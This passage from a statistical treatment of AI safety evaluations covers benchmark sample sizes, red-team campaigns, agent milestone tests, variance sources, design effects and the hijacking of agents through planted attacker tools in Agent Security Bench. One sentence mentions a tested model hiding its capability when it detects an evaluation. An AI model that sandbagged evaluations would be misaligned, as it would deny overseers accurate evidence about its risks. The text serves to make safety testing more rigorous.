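For every claim in the last table, the number of prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to one over the harm rate, so at some rate the evaluator runs out of prompts. If $N$ is the largest feasible number of prompts, $r$ is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one, and $\tau$ is the likelihood ratio that the evaluator requires, the lowest rate at which a clean result can be strong enough is about

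$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}$$

If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one and a clean result must at least halve the odds that the rate is elevated, $p_{\min}$ is about 1.4 in 100,000 for a test of 100,000 prompts. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than that, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that help with chemical or biological weapons is that rare, because nobody has reliable base rates for it.

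The boundary is relative to a budget. A developer who could run a million prompts would lower it tenfold, and generating a million prompts is not hard. Generating a million that are independent and relevant to the harm is another matter. Halving the odds is also a weak requirement; if the odds have to fall by a factor of 100, the boundary for 100,000 prompts rises to about 9 in 100,000. (The factor to require depends on the cost of each kind of error.)

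*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that certifying a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. It proposes proving mathematically that the program works on most inputs, then sampling only the rest. Suppose a proof covers all but a millionth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The failure rate among the remaining inputs then only has to be below one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 clean runs instead of three billion. However, such proofs are hard to obtain for a language model.

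### A clean result compared with one failure

Intuitively, one observed failure should count for more than any number of successes. Kaur finds that this depends on the harm rate. If one of $n$ outputs is harmful, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.30. If the elevated rate stays twice the lower one, the two results carry equal weight at an elevated rate of about 0.13%, and above that the clean result is the stronger evidence. At 0.2%, a clean result divides the odds by 1.68 and one failure multiplies them by 1.19.

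Kaur's most striking example compares two results that both favour the safer hypothesis. She reports that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520, and one with a 0.5% rate should produce between two and three, so a single harmful output suggests the lower rate. As she acknowledges, one failure in 520 prompts counts as evidence of safety whenever the elevated rate is above about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

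All of this concerns how often a model fails. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one reproduced example is almost enough to show that it can, but a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Independence, scoring and the choice of prompts

The formula $(1-p)^n$ requires independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come from a small number of templates. If 520 prompts come from 52 templates, ten from each, then in the worst case the model fails on either all ten prompts from a template or none of them. The test then has only 52 independent trials, and a model with a 1% harm rate produces a clean result 59% of the time instead of 0.5%. For such data, Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. Under that model, a milder correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template gives a clean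 result 2.6% of the time. Such correlation always makes a model that sometimes fails more likely to produce a clean result. Prompts from different templates can also be related, for example if one author wrote them all.

Evaluators can easily count the wrong unit, too. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the developers had sampled five for each prompt. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so Kaur could not calculate the rate per response.

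The likelihood ratio also depends on assumed harm rates. The false-certification table depends less on these assumptions, because a regulator can read its harm rate as the limit. The odds also require an acceptable rate, and this choice strongly affects how many clean prompts are needed. At an elevated rate of 1%, halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 69 if it is zero, and 687 if it is 0.9%.

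Kaur's boundary applies to one scoring rule at a time. A stricter grader that also flags borderline answers finds more failures, which can lift a harm category above the boundary. Suppose that unsafe models give a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 prompts but a borderline one once in 1,000, and that safe models give borderline answers half as often. Halving the odds then takes 1,386 prompts if borderline answers are counted, instead of 138,629. This works only if borderline answers distinguish unsafe models from safe ones, which the evaluator would have to show separately.

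A clean result also gives no evidence about prompts unlike those in the test. A model could fail on nearly everything users ask and still never fail on the benchmark, if the two sets of prompts barely overlap. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, whereas the prompts that matter for catastrophic harm are those of real attackers, and she knows of no large public collection of them.

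### Agents that can try many times

To test an AI agent, which carries out tasks in many steps, an evaluator may split a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. If the agent never succeeds, the result is clean for single attempts, but an agent in use may make many. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts an agent can make before its chance of completing the task becomes too high.

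In the example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The goal is to show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The 40 clean results can't rule out a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row is about 6 in 100,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs such an unbroken run, and the clean results support the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. At the 8.8% rate, it would have a 0.8% chance of finishing within ten attempts and a 1.2% chance within eleven, so the clean results support the limit for only ten attempts.

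When the risk is low and there are many attempts, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk if every failure resets the task. If the agent instead keeps its progress through four milestones, doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by about 16, and by more when there are few attempts. An evaluator who reports a clean result therefore has to say how many attempts it covers and how much progress a failed attempt erases.

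Even then, the result holds only if the agent's chance of success in use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the audit doesn't test this assumption. In their example of how it can fail, one campaign in ten uses an approach that always works and the rest use one that never does. Each milestone, tested from a fresh start, then has a 10% success rate. If attempts were independent, the agent would pass two milestones in two attempts 1% of the time, but it does so 10% of the time.

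### Red-team campaigns as single trials

A passive benchmark detects failures only at the rate they naturally occur. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, search for failures and adapt to what they find. They may succeed against an unsafe model most of the time, even if the failure is extremely rare in ordinary use, so a red-team campaign can avoid the limit on passive benchmarks.

Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. After $n$ independent campaigns without success, the likelihood ratio is

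$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In one of Kaur's illustrations, $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%. A single unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and three divide them by 729. A passive benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to divide the odds by nine.

A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough. If $q_0$ is 85% instead of 10%, five unsuccessful campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6, less than one campaign did at 10%. If both rates are 90%, an unsuccessful campaign is no evidence. For this reason, Kaur rejects the attack success rate as a measure of how good a red-teaming method is. Her rates are invented for illustration, so they show that a campaign that distinguishes safe from unsafe models well would be very valuable, but not that anyone has one.

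A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the previous answers, the prompts are not independent, and one wrong idea at the start can make them all ineffective. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Counting the hundred prompts as a hundred trials would mean dividing the odds by nine a hundred times instead of once. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her method in their own favour.

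Estimating $q_1$ requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Few laboratories report how often their procedure succeeds against such a model. Even if ten out of ten control campaigns succeed, the lower 95% bound on $q_1$ is 74%. At that bound, with $q_0$ at 10%, an unsuccessful campaign would divide the odds by only 3.5. The estimate of $q_1$ will be too high if the model under test hides its capability when it detects an evaluation and the reference model does not. $q_0$ is even harder to measure because that requires a model already known to be acceptable.

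### Testing whether a dangerous capability is absent

Developers also use clean or nearly clean results to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at or above a threshold rate. The paper derives exact tests, power curves, a sequential version, and corrections for testing several capabilities at once.

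The paper also applies the method to published evaluations and concludes that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The conference listing has only an abstract, which names neither the evaluations nor the thresholds, so readers can't check this conclusion.

If the threshold is 1%, a model exactly at the threshold has no successes in 100 trials 37% of the time. Even a clean result in 100 trials therefore cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, so the test has zero power for every model. A clean result can reject the null hypothesis only if there are at least 299 trials. Even with 299 trials, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time passes the test 74% of the time, and one that succeeds 0.5% of the time passes only 22% of the time.

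Outsiders often lack the numbers to repeat this calculation. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one outcome for which the developer gave exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

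## Where the variance of an evaluation score comes from

The sample-size formulas above treat an evaluation as a set of independent results, one per item, so the variance of each result depends only on the true rate (0.16 at a rate of 20%). Real evaluations break this assumption when evaluators run the same item more than once, write many items from one template, start a whole benchmark from one random seed, or give all the outputs to the same few raters. Whether a larger test has a smaller standard error then depends on what the evaluator adds, such as runs, items, templates, seeds or raters.

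### Differences between items and between runs

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Each request $i$ therefore has its own probability $p_i$ of a harmful answer. The measured rate varies because the evaluator could have drawn other requests, and also because the model could have answered the same ones differently. Miller splits the variance of the score accordingly. For $N$ items with $K$ runs each,

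$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{NK}$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of $p_i$ across the population of requests. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single answer to request $i$. More runs average out the randomness in the model's answers but don't change the requests, so $K$ appears only in the second term.

When each result is 0 or 1, the two parts add up to $p(1-p)$, so the split can't be estimated from the standard error of a single-run evaluation. If the model always answers a given request the same way, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1 and repeating a request adds no information. If every request has the same 20% chance of a harmful answer, ten runs of 100 requests give as precise a score as one run of 1,000 requests. The table assumes an even split for the chat model, with 0.08 for each part.

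| Design | Answers to grade | Standard error at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, 1 run each | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 requests, 2 runs each | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 100 requests, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 100 requests, 100 runs each | 10,000 | 2.8 points |
| 200 requests, 1 run each | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 requests, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

With 100 requests, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.08/100), or 2.83 points, however many times each is run. Two hundred requests run once each give the same standard error. Repeated runs are still worthwhile when new items are expensive, but their benefit is limited. In Miller's example, where the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises adding runs until $V_{\text{within}}/K$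 is small compared with $V_{\text{between}}$.

The easiest mistake to make is to treat all the answers as independent. For 100 requests with ten runs each, this would give a standard error of 1.3 points when the true one is 3.0. Averaging the runs of each request first, and then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids this mistake.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, can move variance from $V_{\text{within}}$ to $V_{\text{between}}$ without reducing the total. At temperature 0 the model in theory always picks the most probable word, so $V_{\text{within}}$ should vanish. Suppose the $p_i$ on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature 0 rounds each of them to 0 or 1, which raises $V_{\text{between}}$ from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance with one run per item is 1/4 either way, but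 at temperature 0 more runs can no longer reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The differences between models had about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the choice of items at 0.2 and from the runs at 0.8. A lower temperature can also change the score, which is a better reason to test a model at the temperature its users will get. If the answer is a single word, the evaluator can instead read the model's probability for that word, which removes $V_{\text{within}}$ without changing the model's behavior.

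### These items or the population they stand for

The standard error includes both terms if the claim is about all the requests that users might send. If the claim is about only the 100 requests in the test, the standard error includes only the second term, because the choice of requests then adds no random variation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalized this distinction in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. They analyzed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy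 but not in generalized accuracy.

A model can also pass under one claim and fail under the other on the same data. Suppose the chat model answers each of 100 requests ten times, and 17% of the 1,000 answers are harmful. With the variances in the table above, the standard error for those exact requests is √(0.08/1,000), or 0.9 points, and the 95% upper bound is 18.5%, below the limit of 20%. For the wider population, the standard error is 3.0 points and the upper bound is 21.9%. The regulator's limit applies to the requests that users will send, so the second bound is the relevant one and the model fails.

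Sometimes the goal is to measure performance on the exact items in a test. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the goal is to know those questions. A developer who checks that a repair has closed 50 known loopholes has a similar goal. In such cases the usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √N, overstates the uncertainty. NIST found that on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on those exact questions. The intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and running each question more times narrowed them. A standard error for either kind of accuracy doesn't cover requests unlike those in the benchmark.

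Keller and colleagues also recommend a way to estimate the parts, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success on an item are the sum of the model's ability and an effect belonging to the item, and the item effects follow a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. For example, if a typical request has a 20% chance of a harmful answer, a request with an effect of +1 has a 40% chance, and one with an effect of −1 has an 8% chance. On GPQA-Diamond these models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, with similar estimates of the accuracy itself. They need more assumptions, though, and a developer who relies on the narrower interval to get under a limit should have to show that the assumptions fit. (NIST says that the models offer some means of checking them.)

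Estimates of each part of the variance can also guide the design of the next test. Several models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic task, and extra questions more with the table task. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so balancing a benchmark by such labels may remove little of the variance between questions.

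### How large the two parts are

Chance can change an AI agent's results considerably, because an early choice in a task affects every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much agents' scores vary by chance on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests decide whether the agent's repair works. The study covers three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model was tested in two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools) and at two temperatures. Each of the twelve combinations ran the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

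The standard deviation of the score over the ten repetitions ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst repetition ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation in any combination. It was still 1.0 to 1.8 points, because rounding and the way servers batch requests make the output vary even at temperature 0. In one case, two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then looked for a piece of code in different ways, and only one solved the problem. Temperature 0 also changed what was being measured. In one scaffold, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

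These figures contain no variance between items, because the 500 tasks never changed, but we can estimate it roughly. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the 500 tasks are an independent sample from a wider population, the full standard error of one repetition is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. The runs account for about half of the variance and the choice of tasks for the other half, which is also a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Averaging ten repetitions would cut the standard error from the runs to 0.5 points, but the full standard error only to 1.6. For Devstral-2 in the simpler scaffold, which scored 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the tasks account for about three quarters of the variance.

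Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 80% power, detecting a true difference of 2 points between two agents takes nine repetitions per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. Those numbers are right for a claim about these 500 tasks but too low for a claim about software problems in general. The shortfall is smaller than the calculation for a single agent suggests, because pairing the two agents' results cancels much of the variance between tasks.

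Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks to measure how much of the noise from the items cancels when both models answer the same items. In most comparisons, the noise from the runs exceeded the item noise that remained. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the item part of the standard error was less than half of the run part. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, it was about a sixth, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value. On the 164 coding problems of HumanEval, pairing the results and averaging over runs together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

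A sign-off test compares one model with a fixed limit, so there is no second model to cancel the variance between items, and running the same items more times does not reduce it. Wang found that the success rates of items in most benchmarks fit a particular U-shaped distribution well, with many rates near 0 or 1. For a single model, this distribution makes $V_{\text{between}}$ and $V_{\text{within}}$ exactly equal, which is the even split assumed for the chat model. However, all of Wang's data come from benchmarks that score correct answers, and harmful answers could follow a different pattern.

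Wang also objects to error bars that include only run-to-run noise, and gives those of Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, as an example. These error bars leave out the variance from the choice of tasks, which is large when there are so few.

The run-to-run figures are uncertain. A standard deviation of 1.5 points from ten repetitions is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7. Wang shows that an evaluator can get a much more precise estimate by calculating the variance across runs for each item and then averaging over items. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the per-item estimate. The per-item estimate requires the runs of different items to be independent, and a shared random seed can make them dependent.

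### Related items and the design effect

The intra-cluster correlation $r$ measures how similar results are within a family of prompts, such as prompts from one template. It is the share of a single result's variance that comes from differences between families, and it equals the correlation between two results from the same family.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one result and $m$ the number of prompts in each family. The sum of a family's results has $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$, plus a covariance of $r\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different prompts. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the family's average:

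$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

The score is the average over $N/m$ independent families, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With $r$ = 0.1, it is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 for families of 10 and 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 for families of 25. The table applies both values to a test with 400 requests.

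| | 400 unrelated requests | 40 families of 10 | 16 families of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Standard error at a true rate of 20% | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Equivalent number of independent requests | 400 | 211 | 118 |

If the overall rate is 20%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the families' rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so the model might give harmful answers to 7% of the requests in one family and 33% in another. The design effect also raises the sample sizes calculated earlier. The test with a limit of 20% and a target of 10% requires 83 independent requests, but about 158 requests in families of 10 or 282 in families of 25.

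Adding prompts to existing families soon stops helping. As $m$ grows, the equivalent number of independent requests approaches the number of families divided by $r$. Sixteen families with $r$ = 0.1 can never be worth more than 160 independent requests, even with a thousand prompts in each. (Repeated runs of one item behave the same way, since they are a family whose $r$ is the share of $V_{\text{between}}$ in the total. For ten runs and an even split, the design effect is 5.5, which turns the naive 1.3 points into the correct 3.0.)

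Evaluators can correct the standard error without knowing $r$ beforehand. Miller recommends the clustered standard error. To calculate it, evaluators subtract the overall average from each result, multiply these deviations together for every pair of results in the same group, and add the products to the ordinary variance. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

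| Benchmark | Average group size | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Design effect | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

The last two columns follow from Miller's ratios and the design-effect formula. The values of $r$ are approximate because the groups in DROP and RACE-H vary in size, but they suggest that 0.1 is a mild assumption. DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. None of these benchmarks tests for harm, so the correlation within a family of jailbreak prompts could well be different, and an evaluator should estimate it from the test's own data. When there are few groups, the clustered standard error is less reliable, and the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues tested does better.

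### One random seed for a whole benchmark

Some sources of chance affect every item at once. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found one in Agent Security Bench, which measures how often attackers can hijack an agent. Each of the 400 cases they used gives the agent two harmless tools and one planted by an attacker. The benchmark's code keeps the tool names in an unordered collection, which Python lists in an order that depends on a random seed. The seed therefore determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last, and some agents favor whichever tool comes first.

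Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on a server configured so that repeated runs with the same seed gave identical results. When they changed the seed, the smallest Llama model's results changed on an average of 14% of cases, and at most 17%. Its overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points, because many of the changes cancelled out.

The score varied more between runs than it would if the cases varied independently. Two runs of a case disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so $V_{\text{within}}$ is half the average share of cases on which two runs disagree. With independent cases, a disagreement rate of 13.6% over 400 cases predicts a standard deviation of √(0.068/400), or 1.3 points. Across the seven models, the observed variance averaged 1.7 times the predicted variance. In a simulation with independent cases, a ratio that high occurred in only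 1.6% of 20,000 trials. When each case got its own random order instead of one set by the common seed, the ratio was 0.9.

A seed can do this because all 400 cases share it. They form a single family with $m$ = 400, so a design effect of 1.7 needs a correlation of only 0.7/399, or about 0.002, which would be too small to notice when comparing individual cases. If the correlation stayed the same, a benchmark of 4,000 cases would have a design effect of 8, so adding cases would barely reduce this part of the noise. Averaging over several seeds reduces it, and so does using a separate random order for each case. The size of the ratio is still uncertain because it comes from one benchmark and from three to six seeds per model.

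Many evaluators fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results. On a deterministic server, the run-to-run variance then appears to be zero, but the score still depends on the chosen seed. Fixing the order by a rule can be worse. The attackers' tools in this benchmark have names that begin with a capital letter, so alphabetical sorting puts them first. In that order, 48.2% of attacks on the small Llama model succeeded, compared with 29.5% in reverse order and an average of 38.1% over twelve sets of random orders. Repeating the test would never reveal this difference, because the code uses the same order every time.

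### Faults in the test environment

An evaluation can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Agent Security Bench has only two verdicts, so it counts a crashed or rejected run as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting error. The benchmark reported a 0% attack success rate for these runs, so a sign-off test with the same rule would have cleared a model that never received a question.

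A partial fault is harder to spot. When Bounite and Iklassov tested a defense that puts markers around the user's task, the server rejected up to 71 of the 400 cases for one Mistral model. The benchmark reported that 30.0% of attacks succeeded, about the same as without the defense. But on the 320 cases that worked in all the runs they compared, the defense raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. They propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", with its share reported beside the score. An evaluator can also put bounds on the success rate. In the run with 71 rejections, 120 attacks succeeded, so the rate over all 400 cases must lie between 30.0% (if none of the missing attacks would have succeeded) and 47.8% (if all would have).

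Faults tend to come in batches, so the affected results are correlated as well as biased. The server can also affect results when nothing fails. On another security benchmark, two copies of the same model gave different results on 116 of 397 cases, even though they were started with identical settings and the same seed.

### Disagreement between raters

People who mark outputs as harmful or harmless often disagree, which adds a third term to the variance. Suppose that in the chat model's variance of 0.16, the requests contribute 0.08, the runs 0.05 and the raters 0.03. With 100 requests and one run of each, averaging the marks of three raters instead of using one reduces the standard error from 4.0 points to 3.7. Using 25 raters reduces it to 3.6, whereas using 200 requests with one rater each reduces it to 2.8. When an average score is compared with a limit, adding items is therefore much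 more useful than adding raters, unless new items are very expensive.

When the evaluator compares models by how closely they match human opinion, collecting more ratings per item can instead help more than adding items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used simulations fitted to real ratings, such as judgments of how toxic online comments are. They compared a model that answers just like the human raters with one deliberately made slightly worse. In many of their comparisons, five to ten ratings per item, already more than most benchmarks collect, were too few to show the difference reliably. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the measure, at least 25 ratings per item were needed. For a fixed total number of ratings, it could be better to use fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each.

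Noise in the ratings does not cancel out in the absolute error as it does in an average. Suppose single ratings scatter around an item's average opinion with a standard deviation of 0.5. One model predicts that average exactly, and another is always off by 0.1. With one rating per item, both models seem far off, and the worse one's expected error is only 0.008 higher. With 100 ratings per item, the gap is 0.061. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, adding items again helped more than adding ratings per item. The number of raters to hire therefore depends on the measure, and their figure of 25 is not a general minimum for sign-off tests.

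Their simulations also treat every rating as independent, although in practice one person usually rates many items. A lenient rater lowers the measured harm rate on all of them. If three people mark every output and their personal standards differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of the three has a standard error of 1.7 points from this cause alone, whether the test has 100 requests or 10,000. Only more raters, or a common standard that they all apply, will reduce it. (A single language model that grades every output is the extreme case of a shared rater.)

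## What happens to the error rates when the variance is wrong

An evaluator uses the standard error before the test to decide how many items to run, and afterwards to decide how far below the limit to place the cut-off. If the evaluator overlooks one of the sources of variance just described, the estimated standard error will be too small. If this happens only in planning, the test will have too few items and fail too many safe models. If it also happens in the analysis, the cut-off will be too close to the limit and the test will pass too many dangerous models.

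### Planning mistakes and analysis mistakes

Let $s$ be the standard error the evaluator assumes for the planned number of items, and let $R$ be the true standard error divided by $s$. For simplicity, suppose the standard error is the same at the limit and at the target. In a test planned for 5% false passes and 80% power, the cut-off is 1.645$s$ below the limit and the target is 0.842$s$ below the cut-off, so the target is 2.487$s$ below the limit.

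Suppose the evaluator plans with $s$ but then calculates the correct standard error, $Rs$, from the data. The cut-off moves to 1.645$Rs$ below the limit, and a model at the limit still passes 5% of the time. The target hasn't moved, so it is now only 2.487$s$ − 1.645$Rs$ below the cut-off. Dividing this distance by the true standard error gives

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{2.487}{R} - 1.645\right)$$

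Now suppose the evaluator uses $s$ in the analysis too. The cut-off stays 1.645$s$ below the limit, which is only 1.645/$R$ true standard errors. At the limit,

$$P(\text{false pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-1.645}{R}\right)$$

and the power is Φ(0.842/$R$).

| $R$ | Correct analysis: false passes | Correct analysis: power | Wrong analysis: false passes | Wrong analysis: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 93% | 2% | 85% |
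| 1 | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 1.3 | 5% | 61% | 10% | 74% |
| 1.38 | 5% | 56% | 12% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 51% | 14% | 71% |
| 1.84 | 5% | 38% | 19% | 68% |
| 2 | 5% | 34% | 21% | 66% |

When $R$ is above 1, safe models pass more often under the wrong analysis than under the correct one. A developer who wants to release a model therefore has little reason to look for the mistake, and the results don't reveal it because a false pass looks like any other pass. A planning mistake is easier to notice because the correct standard error turns out larger than expected. As $R$ grows, the false-pass rate under the wrong analysis approaches 50%, the rate it would have if the cut-off were at the limit.

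### Correlated prompts

A standard error is the square root of a variance, so if the evaluator ignores a design effect, $R$ is the square root of that design effect. The rows for $R = 1.38$ and $R = 1.84$ correspond to the design effects of 1.9 and 3.4 calculated earlier for families of 10 and 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1.

The chat model was tested on 400 requests in 16 families of 25. An evaluator who treats the requests as independent calculates a standard error of 2.0 points and a cut-off of 16.7%. The true standard error is 3.7 points, so the correct cut-off is 13.9%. A model with 60 harmful answers, a measured rate of 15%, would pass under the evaluator's cut-off but fail under the correct one.

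If the evaluator gets only the planning wrong, the test of the chat model loses even more power than the table shows. The earlier plan with 83 requests, a limit of 20% and a target of 10% has a power of about 50% with families of 10 and 29% with families of 25, instead of 56% and 38%. Results vary less at a true rate of 10% than at 20%, so when the cut-off moves toward the target, the shift is larger when measured in standard errors at 10% than in standard errors at 20%.

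A larger test does not lower the false-pass rate if the analysis still assumes the wrong variance. Adding new families shrinks the true and assumed standard errors by the same factor, so the rate does not change. Adding prompts to the existing families raises the rate, because the assumed standard error shrinks while the true one hardly changes. If each of the 16 families grows from 25 prompts to 50, the design effect rises to 5.9 and the false-pass rate rises from 19% to 25%. With 100 prompts per family, the false-pass rate is 31%.

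Design effects this large occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, that gives a design effect of 5.90, so 2,400 answers carry as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates many questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was about 0.90 and the design effect was about 40. For a model with 75% accuracy, the naive 95% interval is ±1.2 points and the corrected one is ±7.5 points. A sign-off test that ignored a design effect of 40 would pass 40% of models at the limit.

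Treating every question as independent distorted the results less when *DiagnosticIQ* compared leading models with each other, probably because pairing the results cancels much of the variation between rules. The p-values were about three times too small. A p-value of 0.05 that should have been 0.15 corresponds to an $R$ of about 1.4, compared with more than 6 for the design effect for a single model. The error still mattered for the conclusions, because none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly when the rule was the unit of analysis.

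These calculations use a normal approximation, which is poor when failures are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur warns that the effective sample size, which is the number of prompts divided by the design effect, is only a first-order approximation when used in an exact binomial formula. For 520 prompts in families of 10, with a correlation of 0.1 and a harm rate of 1%, this method gives a 6.4% chance of observing no failures, while the beta-binomial model gives 2.6%. Kaur therefore recommends publishing the exact interval for the actual counts alongside an interval from a model of the correlation.

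### When the assumed variance is too high

An evaluator can also assume too much variance. If this happens only in planning, the test is larger than it needs to be. At $R$ = 0.8, it has 56% more items than necessary and a power of 93%. If the sample size is right but the analysis uses too large a standard error, the cut-off is too far below the limit, and the power becomes

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(2.487 - \frac{1.645}{R}\right)$$

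At $R$ = 0.8, the false-pass rate falls to 2% and power falls to 67%. If the assumed standard error is twice the true one, almost no models at the limit pass, but only 21% of models at the target pass.

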